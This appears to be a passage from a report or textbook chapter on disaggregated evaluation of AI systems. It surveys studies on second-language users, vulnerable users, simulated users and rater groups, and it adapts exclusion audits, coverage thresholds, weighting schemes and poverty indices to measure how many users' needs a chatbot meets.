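In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied how requests were written without stating anything about the user. They took real requests sent to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had an AI model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then sent 5,000 of these translations to 34 publicly available models, and another AI model rated the responses on a five-point scale.

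The chatbots rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses. But poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses, which is a problem for users who want help with organisation or vocabulary. Each extra level on one of the dimensions retained in the analysis was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in overall quality. If the effect is the same at each step, going from the lowest level to the highest would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.2 points higher.

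Some of this effect has little to do with English. A request with the lowest level of content is vague or off-topic, and a native speaker who wrote one would also get a worse response. The effect of mechanics is better evidence of a disadvantage for second-language writers, because a misspelt request can still contain all the necessary information. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, requests with better spelling still got better responses, but those with better grammar got slightly worse ones.

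The rating model's scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.55), and no second-language writers took part. Real writers may make different mistakes from those an AI model generates. They may also notice a poor response and ask again, but the study covered only the first response.

Writing in one's first language may not avoid the problem. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) asked models questions that did not depend on any culture, in English and 13 other languages. No model did better in any other language than in English. For French and Chinese, which have a lot of training data, the disadvantage was about half the average. People who are more comfortable in another language may therefore have to choose between using that language, in which the chatbot works less well, and using English, which they write less well.

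### Advice that is safe for some people

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can also put some users at more risk than others. For example, advice to skip breakfast may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this by collecting answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7.

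The judge rated every answer once for a generic user and again for particular people. Professionals in health and finance had written their profiles, which included details such as income, debts, illness and social support. The answers typically scored 5, or "safe", for a generic user. They scored 5 or 6 for people with low vulnerability, but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people.

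Kempermann and colleagues tested whether answers improve when users mention their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the person to each question and collected new answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but it stayed about a point below the score for a generic user. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that users said they would mention and those that professionals considered most relevant, since the two lists were much the same.

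The direction of these results is plausible, but the size is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the AI judge against human experts. Details about debt and chronic illness may make the judge score any answer lower, including a good one. They could have tested for this by adding advice that experts consider safe for the vulnerable person and checking whether the judge still marked it down. The study is more convincing as a criticism of safety tests designed around only one user than as a measurement of how dangerous the chatbots are.

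### Simulated users and recruited people

The chatbot tests above used invented people. An AI model can also play the user for a whole conversation, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works. They chose 18 customer service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did some of the tasks by chatting with the agent, which ran on GPT-4o. A task counted as a success only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gave the user all the required information.

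In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. These were the success rates:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |
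| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points |

The gap between dialects remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of Black speakers had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in each of the other groups, so the 33.4% is less certain than the rest. Among younger adults, the differences between countries were small and not significant. The design can't separate dialect from race, because everyone in one dialect group was white and everyone in the other was Black.

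The researchers read 45 of the agent's failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone, for example because of a misunderstanding. Some of these mistakes may have happened because the product is hard to use, and others because the experiment required participants to follow written instructions about an order they had never placed.

Simulated users would have given a misleadingly reassuring result. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to those on which it always did. The average with simulated users was therefore 50% by design, close to the 45% for Americans. But at each level, the success rate with people differed from the rate with simulated users by 15 points on average. People succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where the simulated user never had,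 and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. These errors partly cancelled out in the average. (Some of the difference at the extremes is chance. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, which is how a task got into the hardest category.)

The simulation also matched some groups of people less closely than others. The average difference was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The results also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with one simulated user and 76% with another, a difference nearly as large as the gap between dialects.

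*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. A test with simulated users will tend to miss the problems of people who explain themselves in stages or don't know the right word for what they want.

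Simulation can still help to establish causes that are hard to isolate with real people. If a chatbot gives a worse answer when only the user's description changes, the description caused the difference. Simulated users can also find faults quickly and repeat a test after every change to the product. They can't show how many real people have a problem, or reveal a need that nobody wrote into the simulation. For example, an AI model playing a blind customer reads the chatbot's text directly, so the test would miss an unlabelled button. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also warns that simulations may misrepresent marginalised groups, whose behaviour evaluators often most want to learn about.

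### Rankings by different groups of raters

Preference rankings use real people's judgments. HUMAINE, the study by Petrova and colleagues in which age affected rankings more than ethnicity or politics, recruited its participants. It sampled them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within the US and UK, and collected at least 1,848 comparisons in each of 22 groups. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities.

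Older people were more likely to call a tie. On overall preference, the share of ties was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. On how well the models did the task, it rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users may find it harder to tell the models apart on this point. Since participants chose the topics, older users may instead have asked about things on which the models were equally good.

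On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all comparisons were ties. Most conversations were ordinary requests for information, which give a model little opportunity to behave unsafely. A ranking based on such conversations can't show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to vulnerable people.

The study's statistical method also can't detect preferences specific to combinations of groups. It gives each model an overall score and adjusts it separately for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, so if older Hispanic users disliked a model that older users and Hispanic users generally liked, the rankings would not show it. The study didn't group people by disability or first language. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if AI firms want representative samples, but they have published the data for others to check. The dataset has since grown to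 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

Even with better groups, preference votes don't directly measure performance. A rater may prefer one of two chatbots but find both useless, and people who can't operate the website don't vote at all.

### When a high average hides a failure

An average most easily hides a serious failure when it affects few people. Suppose that 1% of a recogniser's users have dysarthria and get Whisper's word error rate of 17.8%, while the other 99% get a rate of 5%. If everyone speaks the same number of words, the overall rate is 5.13%. Reducing the 17.8% to the winning team's 8.1% would more than halve the errors for users with dysarthria but lower the overall rate only to 5.03%. A developer who watched only the overall rate would hardly notice the original problem or the improvement.

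In other tests, the average was enough to judge the system. A model that answers 53% of blind people's questions correctly is unreliable whichever blind people use it, and a shopping agent that succeeds 45% of the time is also unreliable. GPT-4's accuracy on science questions was high and barely changed with how the user was described, so the average was a fair summary for everyone described in that experiment.

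As with the intersectional groups in Gender Shades, a high average limits how badly a system can serve a large group, but not a small one. A system that works for 95% of users must work for at least 90% of a group that makes up half of them and 75% of a group that makes up a fifth, but it could fail every member of a group that makes up a twentieth. These limits assume that the test includes each group in proportion to its share of users. Even a perfect score on photographs taken by sighted people doesn't guarantee that a system will work for blind people.

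## Measuring how many people's needs are met

Separate scores show which users a system serves badly, but a buyer or regulator may also want to know how many of these users there are. Engineers at Cambridge have a method for estimating that number for products such as telephones, but it needs some changes before an evaluator can use it on AI.

### The Cambridge exclusion audit

An exclusion audit estimates how many British adults can't use a product because it demands more than they can do. Goodman-Deane, Waller and colleagues, in *Estimating Exclusion*, describe the steps:

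1. The assessor chooses a goal, such as making a call on a landline telephone, and states her assumptions, such as good lighting and a quiet room.
2. She breaks the goal into tasks: pick up the receiver, dial the number, speak, and replace the receiver.
3. She rates how much each task demands of the user's vision, hearing, thinking, dexterity, reach and locomotion (which includes walking and balancing). For most of these she compares the task with everyday ones. Lifting the receiver, for example, might be about as hard as picking up a mug and easier than picking up a bag of potatoes. For thinking, she picks relevant items from a list, such as reading a short newspaper article.
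4. A program compares these demands with the abilities of 7,168 people who answered a national disability survey in 1996/97. It flags everyone who falls short on at least one demand.
5. Each respondent represents a known number of adults in the population. The program adds up these numbers for the people it has flagged.

To assess the whole call, she usually enters the highest demand that any of the tasks makes on each ability.

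In the telephone example, about 1.8 million adults lack the dexterity to pick up the receiver. If a designer removed that demand and changed nothing else, only about 1.3 million more people could do the task. The other 500,000 also cannot meet another demand, such as hearing. This overlap cannot be calculated from separate statistics on dexterity and hearing, so the audit needs a survey that measured all the abilities in the same people.

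Waller, Langdon and Clarkson, in *Using disability data to estimate design exclusion*, apply the method to a mobile phone. They estimate that 5.0 million of 45.6 million adults could not plug in the charger, whose lead was on the floor, and that 5.5 million could not insert the SIM card. Because 4.2 million people are in both groups, the two tasks together exclude 6.3 million.

Offering a second way to do something can greatly reduce exclusion. At a pedestrian crossing, about 450,000 adults could not see the green man and 690,000 could not hear the beeping, but only 80,000 could do neither. That is still about 12 times the number expected if sight and hearing loss were unrelated. Waller and colleagues also warn that adding ways to use a product can make it more confusing, and so exclude some of the people they were meant to help.

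Estimates of how many people a product excludes are rough because the survey behind them is old, was designed to plan welfare support, and has questions on thinking that are a poor match for using products. The ratings of a product's demands are also subjective. Waller, Goodman-Deane and colleagues (2009), in *Developing a method for assessing product inclusivity*, asked 31 people without training, mostly students, to rate the demands of a telephone and a battery charger. The researchers called a rating consistent if at least 10 of 14 people marked it within the same third of the scale. Only 46% of the ratings passed this test on a four-point scale, and 12% on a two-point scale. People agreed more about which task demanded the most of each ability, with 60–80% choosing the same one. An audit is therefore probably better at showing designers what to fix than at counting the people excluded.

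### What changes with AI

A chatbot's demands on a user's reading and concentration vary with each answer, unlike the weight of a telephone receiver, which is the same on every call. The chatbot may answer one question in a short sentence and the next in six dense paragraphs, and its demands may change again when the developer updates the model. Suppose a user can follow 70% of a chatbot's answers. An audit based on the most demanding answer would count him as excluded, and one based on the average answer might count him as served. Neither category describes well a user who can follow most answers but not all of them.

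Unlike a telephone, which transmits any voice, a voice assistant also has to recognize the user's words. The survey included a question about whether strangers could understand the respondent's speech, but strangers may understand people whom a speech recognizer does not. It had no questions that would show which language people spoke or whether they could spot a false answer.

An evaluator of AI therefore has to measure success directly, by having people use the system several times and recording how often they succeed. The evaluator can still use parts of the audit, such as counting each person once however many problems they have, weighting the participants to match the population, and giving credit for a second mode only if the person can use it.

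The audit also can't easily account for people who do the same task in different ways. In *Evaluating inclusivity using quantitative personas*, Goodman-Deane, Waller and colleagues suggest replacing the survey respondents with a few dozen fictional people, each representing a known number of real ones. They grouped 2,225 respondents with moderate impairments into 35 clusters and turned clusters into personas. An assessor can consider, for example, that someone with a walking stick has only one hand free to carry a tray across a café. An evaluator could ask how each persona would phrase a request to a chatbot. But the assessor still has to guess how the persona would behave, and the result for everyone in the cluster depends on that one guess.

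### Five summary measures

An evaluator who has a score for each group can combine the scores in several ways. In the formulas, G is the number of groups, p is the fraction of all users who belong to a group, s is that group's score, and "sum" means the sum over all groups.

- Mean = sum of p × s
- Equal-weight mean = (sum of s) / G
- Performance gap = highest s − lowest s
- Worst-group performance = lowest s
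- Coverage at threshold t = sum of p over the groups with s ≥ t

Exclusion is 1 minus coverage. The gap here is between the best-served and worst-served groups, since there may be more than two.

Suppose a company is choosing between two customer service chatbots, X and Y. Each chatbot's score is the share of requests it handles correctly. For simplicity, each customer belongs to only one group.

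| Customers | Share | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the needs below | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Write in a second language | 12% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Need short, plain answers | 6% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Use a screen reader | 2% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The measures disagree about which is better:

| Measure | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.904 | 0.881 | X |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.660 | 0.758 | Y |
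| Performance gap | 0.66 | 0.45 | Y |
| Worst-group performance | 0.30 | 0.45 | Y |
| Coverage at 0.80 | 80% | 98% | Y |
| Coverage at 0.95 | 80% | 0% | X |

If 1,000 customers make one request each, X handles about 22 more of them correctly than Y, with 48 more in the largest group and 26 fewer in the other three combined. X is the better choice if the company cares only about the total. Y is better if the company wants as many customers as possible to have a chatbot that works at least four times in five.

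Worst-group performance reflects only how well the worst-served group does. A chatbot that scored 0.45 for all customers would equal Y on this measure and have a smaller gap between groups, even though Y serves some customers better and no group worse.

### Choosing a threshold

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Coverage of X | Coverage of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 98% | 100% |
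| 0.50 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0% |

Y's coverage drops from 80% to zero when the threshold rises just above 0.90, although a customer would hardly notice the difference between a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 91%. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can make either chatbot win. The evaluator should therefore choose it beforehand and also publish coverage at several other thresholds.

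The best basis for the choice is what happens to the user when the system fails. If a customer asking for a branch's opening hours can recognize a wrong answer and ask again, a success rate of 0.80 gives her a 96% chance of a correct answer within two attempts, if errors are independent. But if opening an account takes five correct answers, only 33% of customers will finish at that rate. For 80% to finish, each answer must be right about 96% of the time. In the largest group, 82% of customers would finish with X and 59% with Y, so X's win at the higher threshold may be important.

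The right threshold may also differ between users. Someone who can glance at a bank statement can catch a chatbot's mistake about her balance. A blind customer who relies on the chatbot to read the statement can't check its answers as easily, so she may need a more accurate chatbot.

An evaluator who has no idea which threshold to use could average coverage over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the mean score. A group with a score of 0.96 counts as served at 96% of the thresholds, so it contributes 0.96 times its share. Using the mean therefore gives a threshold of 0.05 the same weight as one of 0.80. If the evaluator considers only thresholds between 0.50 and 0.90, average coverage is about 90% for X and 96% for Y.

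### Weighting by people or by need

The mean gives each person the same weight, while the equal-weight mean gives each group the same weight. In the example, a screen-reader user has 40 times as much influence on the equal-weight mean as a customer in the largest group, because the screen-reader group is one-fortieth the size.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, allow any compromise between the two. They first divide a system's performance in each language by the best possible performance, or by the best that any language has achieved, to get a utility between 0 and 1. They then give each language a weight:

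weight of a language = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Here n is the number of speakers, and τ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1 that the evaluator chooses. The overall score is the sum of weight × utility. Every speaker counts equally when τ = 1, and every language counts equally when τ = 0. A language with 100 million speakers has 100 times the weight of a language with 1 million when τ = 1, 10 times the weight when τ = 0.5, and the same weight when τ = 0.

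The choice of τ changes which languages developers should work on. Blasi and colleagues find that the largest gains at τ = 1 come from languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. Intermediate values favour widely spoken but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Near τ = 0, the priorities are small and often endangered languages, such as Warlpiri in Australia, and scores are much lower. The question-answering tests covered 17 of about 6,500 languages, so perfect results in all 17 would give a score of only 0.3% at τ = 0.

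The same formula works for the two chatbots, with each group's share in place of the number of speakers. X scores higher at τ = 1 (0.904 to 0.881), Y scores higher at τ = 0.5 (0.840 to 0.810), and they tie at about τ = 0.75. To choose between them, a company only has to agree on whether τ should be above or below about 0.75, not on its exact value.

A serious weakness of equal weighting is that the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the users. If she split the largest group into eight by type of phone, and each type had the same scores as the original group, X would win on the equal-weight mean even though nothing had changed for any customer. The ordinary mean would stay the same. Equal weights make more sense when there is an independent reason to count each category, as there may be for languages if each is considered worth preserving.

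Weighting by people can overstate how well a product meets people's needs if the evaluator counts only current users. People whom the product has failed tend to stop using it, so their weight shrinks and the mean rises. Each group's weight should be its share of the population that the product is supposed to serve.

Later researchers have used both kinds of weight. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark that collects results for many languages, reports each task's score at τ = 1 and τ = 0. It uses the best result any system has achieved in each language, so a high score means that a good system exists for most speakers, though speakers of different languages may need different systems.

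*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) weights languages by economic output instead. For each country, it multiplies gross domestic product by the share of people who speak the language, then adds the results. Suppose two languages have ten million speakers each, one in a country that produces $50,000 per person and the other in a country that produces $2,000. The first language gets 25 times the weight. This weighting reasonably describes companies' incentives, and Blasi and colleagues found that economic output predicted the number of research papers on a language better than its number of speakers did. But it would be a poor measure of whether people's needs are met, because it gives less weight to the needs of the poor.

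The same paper points to a cost that accuracy scores don't measure. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and users often pay by the token. Speakers of Finnish, Maltese or Estonian need about twice as many tokens as English speakers for the same task. A model could therefore score equally well in all four languages but cost these speakers about twice as much to use.

### People hidden within a group

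The coverage figures for X and Y count a whole group as served if its mean score is above the threshold. But a group can have a high mean even if the system never works for some of its members, as with version 1 of the bank's chatbot. If every customer of X and Y either always succeeded or always failed, true coverage would equal the mean score at any threshold. X would then rank higher, with 90.4% to Y's 88.1%.

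The error can be very large when a group's mean is close to the threshold. Y scores 0.82 for customers who need plain answers. If 90% of them had a success rate just below 0.80 and the other 10% had a rate of 1, the mean would still be 0.82, but only a tenth of the group would be served at a threshold of 0.80. In general:

largest possible share of a group below the threshold = (1 − s) / (1 − t)

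This applies when the group's mean s is above t. When s is below t, the calculation can make the opposite error. X scores 0.78 for customers who write in a second language, so the calculation counts none of them as served, though up to 97.5% of them could have a success rate of 0.80.

Blasi and colleagues found that question answering in Swahili worked about 10% less well for speakers of the coastal variety in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. They had data this detailed for only a few languages, and for the rest they assumed that one standard version suited all speakers.

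The solution is to test each person several times and calculate coverage from individual success rates:

coverage = number of people with a success rate of at least t / number of people tested

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of one person's success rate, so estimating rates for individuals takes more data than estimating a group mean. An evaluator who can run only one attempt per person should report the result as the share of people whose group passed, without claiming that each of those people is well served.

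### How badly a system fails people

Economists had a similar debate about poverty. The usual measure was the headcount, the share of people with incomes below a poverty line. Amartya Sen criticized it in *Poverty* (1976) and proposed an alternative. He argued that a measure of poverty should rise whenever a poor person loses income or a poor person's money goes to someone richer. The headcount meets neither condition, and it may even fall if the poorest person in a country gives money to someone just below the line.

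Exclusion also counts people without measuring how far below the threshold their scores fall. If X's score for screen-reader users fell from 0.30 to zero, its coverage at the 0.80 threshold would not change. If its score for second-language writers rose from 0.78 to 0.80, coverage would rise from 80% to 92%. A developer who wants to raise coverage therefore has a reason to help the people just below the threshold and neglect those the system serves worst.

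Sen's own index combines the headcount H with the poor's average shortfall I, as a fraction of the poverty line, and a measure of inequality among the poor G:

P = H × [I + (1 − I) × G]

It takes account of how poor people are, but analysts can't split it neatly into contributions from different groups. In the late 1970s Erik Thorbecke, who was advising on food poverty in Kenya, began looking for a simpler measure. The result, which Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, describe 25 years after its publication, is now standard in international poverty statistics. An evaluator can adapt it to AI as follows:

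depth-sensitive exclusion = sum of p × ((t − s) / t)^α, over the groups with s < t

The exponent α sets how much extra weight goes to the worst failures. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary headcount. At α = 1 each group counts in proportion to its shortfall, and at α = 2 a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. As α grows, the result depends more and more on the worst-served group alone. These are the results for the two chatbots, where lower is better:

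| α | X at 0.80 | Y at 0.80 | X at 0.95 | Y at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

At a threshold of 0.80, X looks ten times as bad as Y by headcount but only about 3.5 times as bad with α = 1, because most of the people X excludes are second-language writers, who miss the threshold by just 0.02. At 0.95, all of Y's customers fall below the threshold, but most only slightly. X's lead by headcount therefore becomes small at α = 1, and Y does better at α = 2. Accounting for how far people fall below the threshold makes the comparison less sensitive to its exact value.

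The analogy with poverty is limited because extra income almost always helps a poor person, but a chatbot that completes 40% of payments may be no more useful than one that completes 20% if the customer still has to phone the bank. The 40% chatbot could even be worse if she comes to rely on it. The index is also harder to explain than a headcount. Most readers understand "X fails one customer in five", while "0.012" is useful only for comparisons. Publishing the headcount with the average shortfall of those below the threshold would give readers most of the information.

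### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A developer can reduce a performance gap by helping the worse-served group or by harming the better-served one. The second approach is called levelling down. The bank, for example, could have levelled down by removing its English button label.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common methods for making AI fairer routinely narrow gaps between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the system identifies 90 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer and 70 of every 100 Black patients who will. The developer can have it flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches 80 of them but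 also causes more false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the developer could still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, until the system catches only 80 of them too. The system would then miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, with no benefit to Black patients.

Fairness software can lower one group's rate without anyone intending it. The software typically looks for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the system's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalize the groups is usually to change some of these decisions in both, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of computer vision in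 which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Reports often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell which groups gained or lost.

Other measures of inequality share this weakness. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. *GlobalBench* uses it to compare performance across languages. A system that was equally bad in every language would score 0, the best possible value. A high coefficient can also mislead when test sets are missing. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) reports an average of 0.77 for Indian languages, higher than estimates for world income, but many of the 23 languages had no test set for a given task. If five languages had identical scores and the other 18 counted as zero, the coefficient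 would be 0.78, so much of the reported inequality could come from missing tests.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. Lowering one group's performance doesn't help a developer meet the minimum, and it can't raise coverage or worst-group performance either. They tested this on a standard set of census records, setting a minimum for the share of each group that received a positive decision. As they raised the minimum, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell sharply at high minimums because the correct decision for more than 75% of the people was negative. They show results only for the data they used to tune the system, so the minimum might not hold for new people.

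A minimum also permits large gaps above it. With a minimum of 0.80, a chatbot passes if it scores 0.99 for one group and 0.80 for another. That may be acceptable for customer service, where a good answer for one customer doesn't disadvantage anyone else. It is harder to accept if the two groups are competing for the same jobs and the system judges one of them more accurately.

Levelling down can occasionally be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. This temporary measure was meant to help extend marriage to everyone. A developer could similarly hold back a product that works well for most customers until it also works for screen-reader users. The delay would give the company a financial reason to fix the problem, whereas making the released product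 worse for everyone else would not help screen-reader users.

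## Choosing which needs and groups to test

Coverage and worst-group performance reflect only the needs and groups that an evaluator has tested. A chatbot could reach 98% coverage in a test that included nobody who reads with a braille display. No evaluation can include every need, so the evaluator has to choose, and the right choice depends partly on the kind of test she is planning.

### Designing the test

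An evaluator first needs a purpose. Barocas and colleagues distinguish between showing that a gap exists and finding its cause. Counting completions can show that screen-reader users often fail to complete a form, but watching a few of them try may reveal more about why. The evaluator also has to decide whether to study what happened to particular people or what may happen to users in general. ProPublica, a news organisation, did the first when it examined the risk scores that a program for predicting reoffending had given to specific defendants. Studies of the second kind, such as NIST's face recognition tests, are usually harder to design.

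Who runs the evaluation affects when it can happen and what it can cover. Developers know how their system works and can test it before release, but they seldom publish the results, and outsiders may not trust them. Independent evaluators have more credibility and may notice problems that developers overlook. However, they often have less money, can usually see only the system's inputs and outputs, and may get access only after the system has harmed people.

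Testing the whole system shows what users experience. Testing one component can help locate a fault, but it can also hide a failure. If an evaluator tests face identification only on photographs in which the software has already detected a face, the test leaves out everyone whose face the software did not detect. An evaluator who sends typed questions straight to a chatbot's language model won't notice that some people can't open the chat window.

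Where a system is tested also matters. Laboratory tests are cheaper and easier to control, but they leave out the setting in which people use the system. For example, a guard may overrule the face recognition system at an office door, and a council employee may correct a chatbot's mistake before it does harm.

The evaluator can get data by reusing an existing dataset, gathering material from the web, taking records from the system's own use, or collecting new data from people. Existing datasets are cheap but often contain few people from small groups. Records of use reflect real conditions but contain little or nothing from people who could not use the system. Collecting new data costs the most and gives the evaluator the most control, because she can ask people about their needs, get their consent and pay them. It can still exclude people, though. Barocas and colleagues cite research in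 which many disabled people could not record and upload the speech or video samples that would have helped improve the technology for them.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to vary other conditions that affect performance, such as lighting and device. If she tests face detection only in good light, her comparison between skin tones will be cleaner, but she will miss that poor light causes more trouble for people with darker skin. If everyone in a test uses a new laptop, she could miss a problem that screen-reader users have only on old phones.

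### Confirmatory and exploratory evaluations

A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and aims to give conclusive evidence. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems, and the evaluator has much more freedom in how to look for them. Because a confirmatory evaluation must account for everything else that could affect the result, Barocas and colleagues consider it most feasible when it covers only a few groups and few other factors affect the system. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

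Confirmatory tests suit needs that the evaluator can define clearly and for which she can recruit enough people. For example, she could state beforehand that at least 80% of screen-reader users should complete an application without help, then test whether they do. Exploratory tests are better for needs that are rare, varied or poorly understood. People with aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke, may have trouble finding words, understanding them or both, so a single success rate for 20 of them would be hard to interpret. Combinations of needs usually require exploratory tests too, because few people have any particular combination.

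An exploratory test can still prove that a fault exists. If a screen reader announces the payment button only as "button", one blind tester is enough to reveal the problem. The evaluator needs a larger test to estimate how many blind people the fault stops from paying, or to find out whether the repaired version works well for them. A sensible order is therefore to explore many needs with a few people each, repair the obvious faults, and then run confirmatory tests on the most important needs with new participants.

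### Finding needs that might cause trouble

Standard lists, such as the one in EN 301 549, are the quickest source of candidates, and a developer would find it hard to dismiss a need that a European standard includes. But lists contain only what their writers already knew about, and a longer list may not fix this. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2025) contains 253 questions about an AI system and the organisation behind it, drawn from guidelines, earlier research and suggestions by GPT-4o. The researchers tried the questions out on 70 AI-generated personas with jobs in AI, so there is no evidence yet that the questions help real teams find users they had overlooked.

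The evaluator can also start with what the system requires of its users and identify who might be unable to meet those requirements, as in an exclusion audit. Suppose a benefits chatbot requires a photograph of a payslip. The user then needs enough sight to frame the picture, a steady hand, a camera and a payslip, which someone paid in cash may not have. A list of disabilities would not include lacking a payslip. But the evaluator has to imagine each difficulty, and people easily overlook difficulties they have never had.

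People who can't use the system already know about some of these difficulties. One way to reach them is to keep asking who is missing, as the Toronto centre does. According to Treviranus, the centre's designers deliberately start without a hypothesis and recruit people with experience the designers themselves lack. An evaluator can similarly ask each participant who would find the system harder to use than they did. She will also need help from libraries, advice centres or caseworkers to find people who gave up on it.

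This is the best of the methods for finding needs that nobody on the team has thought of, but Treviranus gives no rule for when to stop. An evaluator could stop after two rounds that reveal no new kind of failure, though she might miss a rare need that a third round would have found. Participation also takes time and effort. Barocas and colleagues cite the argument that it is itself unjust to make disadvantaged people do extra work so that a product will serve them, which is at least a good reason to pay them properly.

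### Searching for clusters of errors

A computer can look for badly served groups without anyone naming them first. In the usual method, the evaluator runs the system on many examples with known answers, and software represents each example as a list of numbers, with similar examples getting similar lists. A second program then sorts the examples into clusters, using both these lists and which examples the system got wrong. A person or an AI model then tries to describe what the examples in a cluster with many errors have in common.

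The last step is difficult. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. The students wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on broccoli on a pizza. The researchers tested these hypotheses on a new sample of matching photographs, and counted one as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object. The students were right 35% of the time when they saw random errors, and 49% and 73% of the time when they saw errors clustered by two other methods. Only the 73% was significantly higher than the 35%.

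Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters. A description that fitted more of the photographs in a cluster was not significantly more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the software, which looks for errors, may select the pizzas the model got wrong and leave out those it got right.

Newer methods are better at recovering weaknesses that researchers already know about. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four image collections with known groups of errors. For each known group, it took the best-matching cluster and measured what share of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The average share was 78–100% for the paper's own method, 41–86% for Domino, which had done best in the student experiment, and 0–25% for the two weakest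 methods. The paper's method works only on models that first identify features a person can understand, such as hair colour, and it needs labels for those features. *HiBug2* (2025) takes a related approach, labelling the features of each image before grouping, because methods that cluster first often produce groups whose images have little in common.

The most recent evidence on data with unknown weaknesses comes from medicine. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and used software to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, race and other illnesses. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the software exposes larger gaps than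 conventional reporting.

This comparison favours the software, because the software sorted the images partly by the model's own answers. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, and 61% of the hearts were. The low accuracy mainly reflects how many of the model's positive answers are wrong, which may have little to do with any type of patient. The two groups with the next lowest accuracy also had unusually many positive answers. Accuracy in the other twelve groups ranged only from 83% to 92%.

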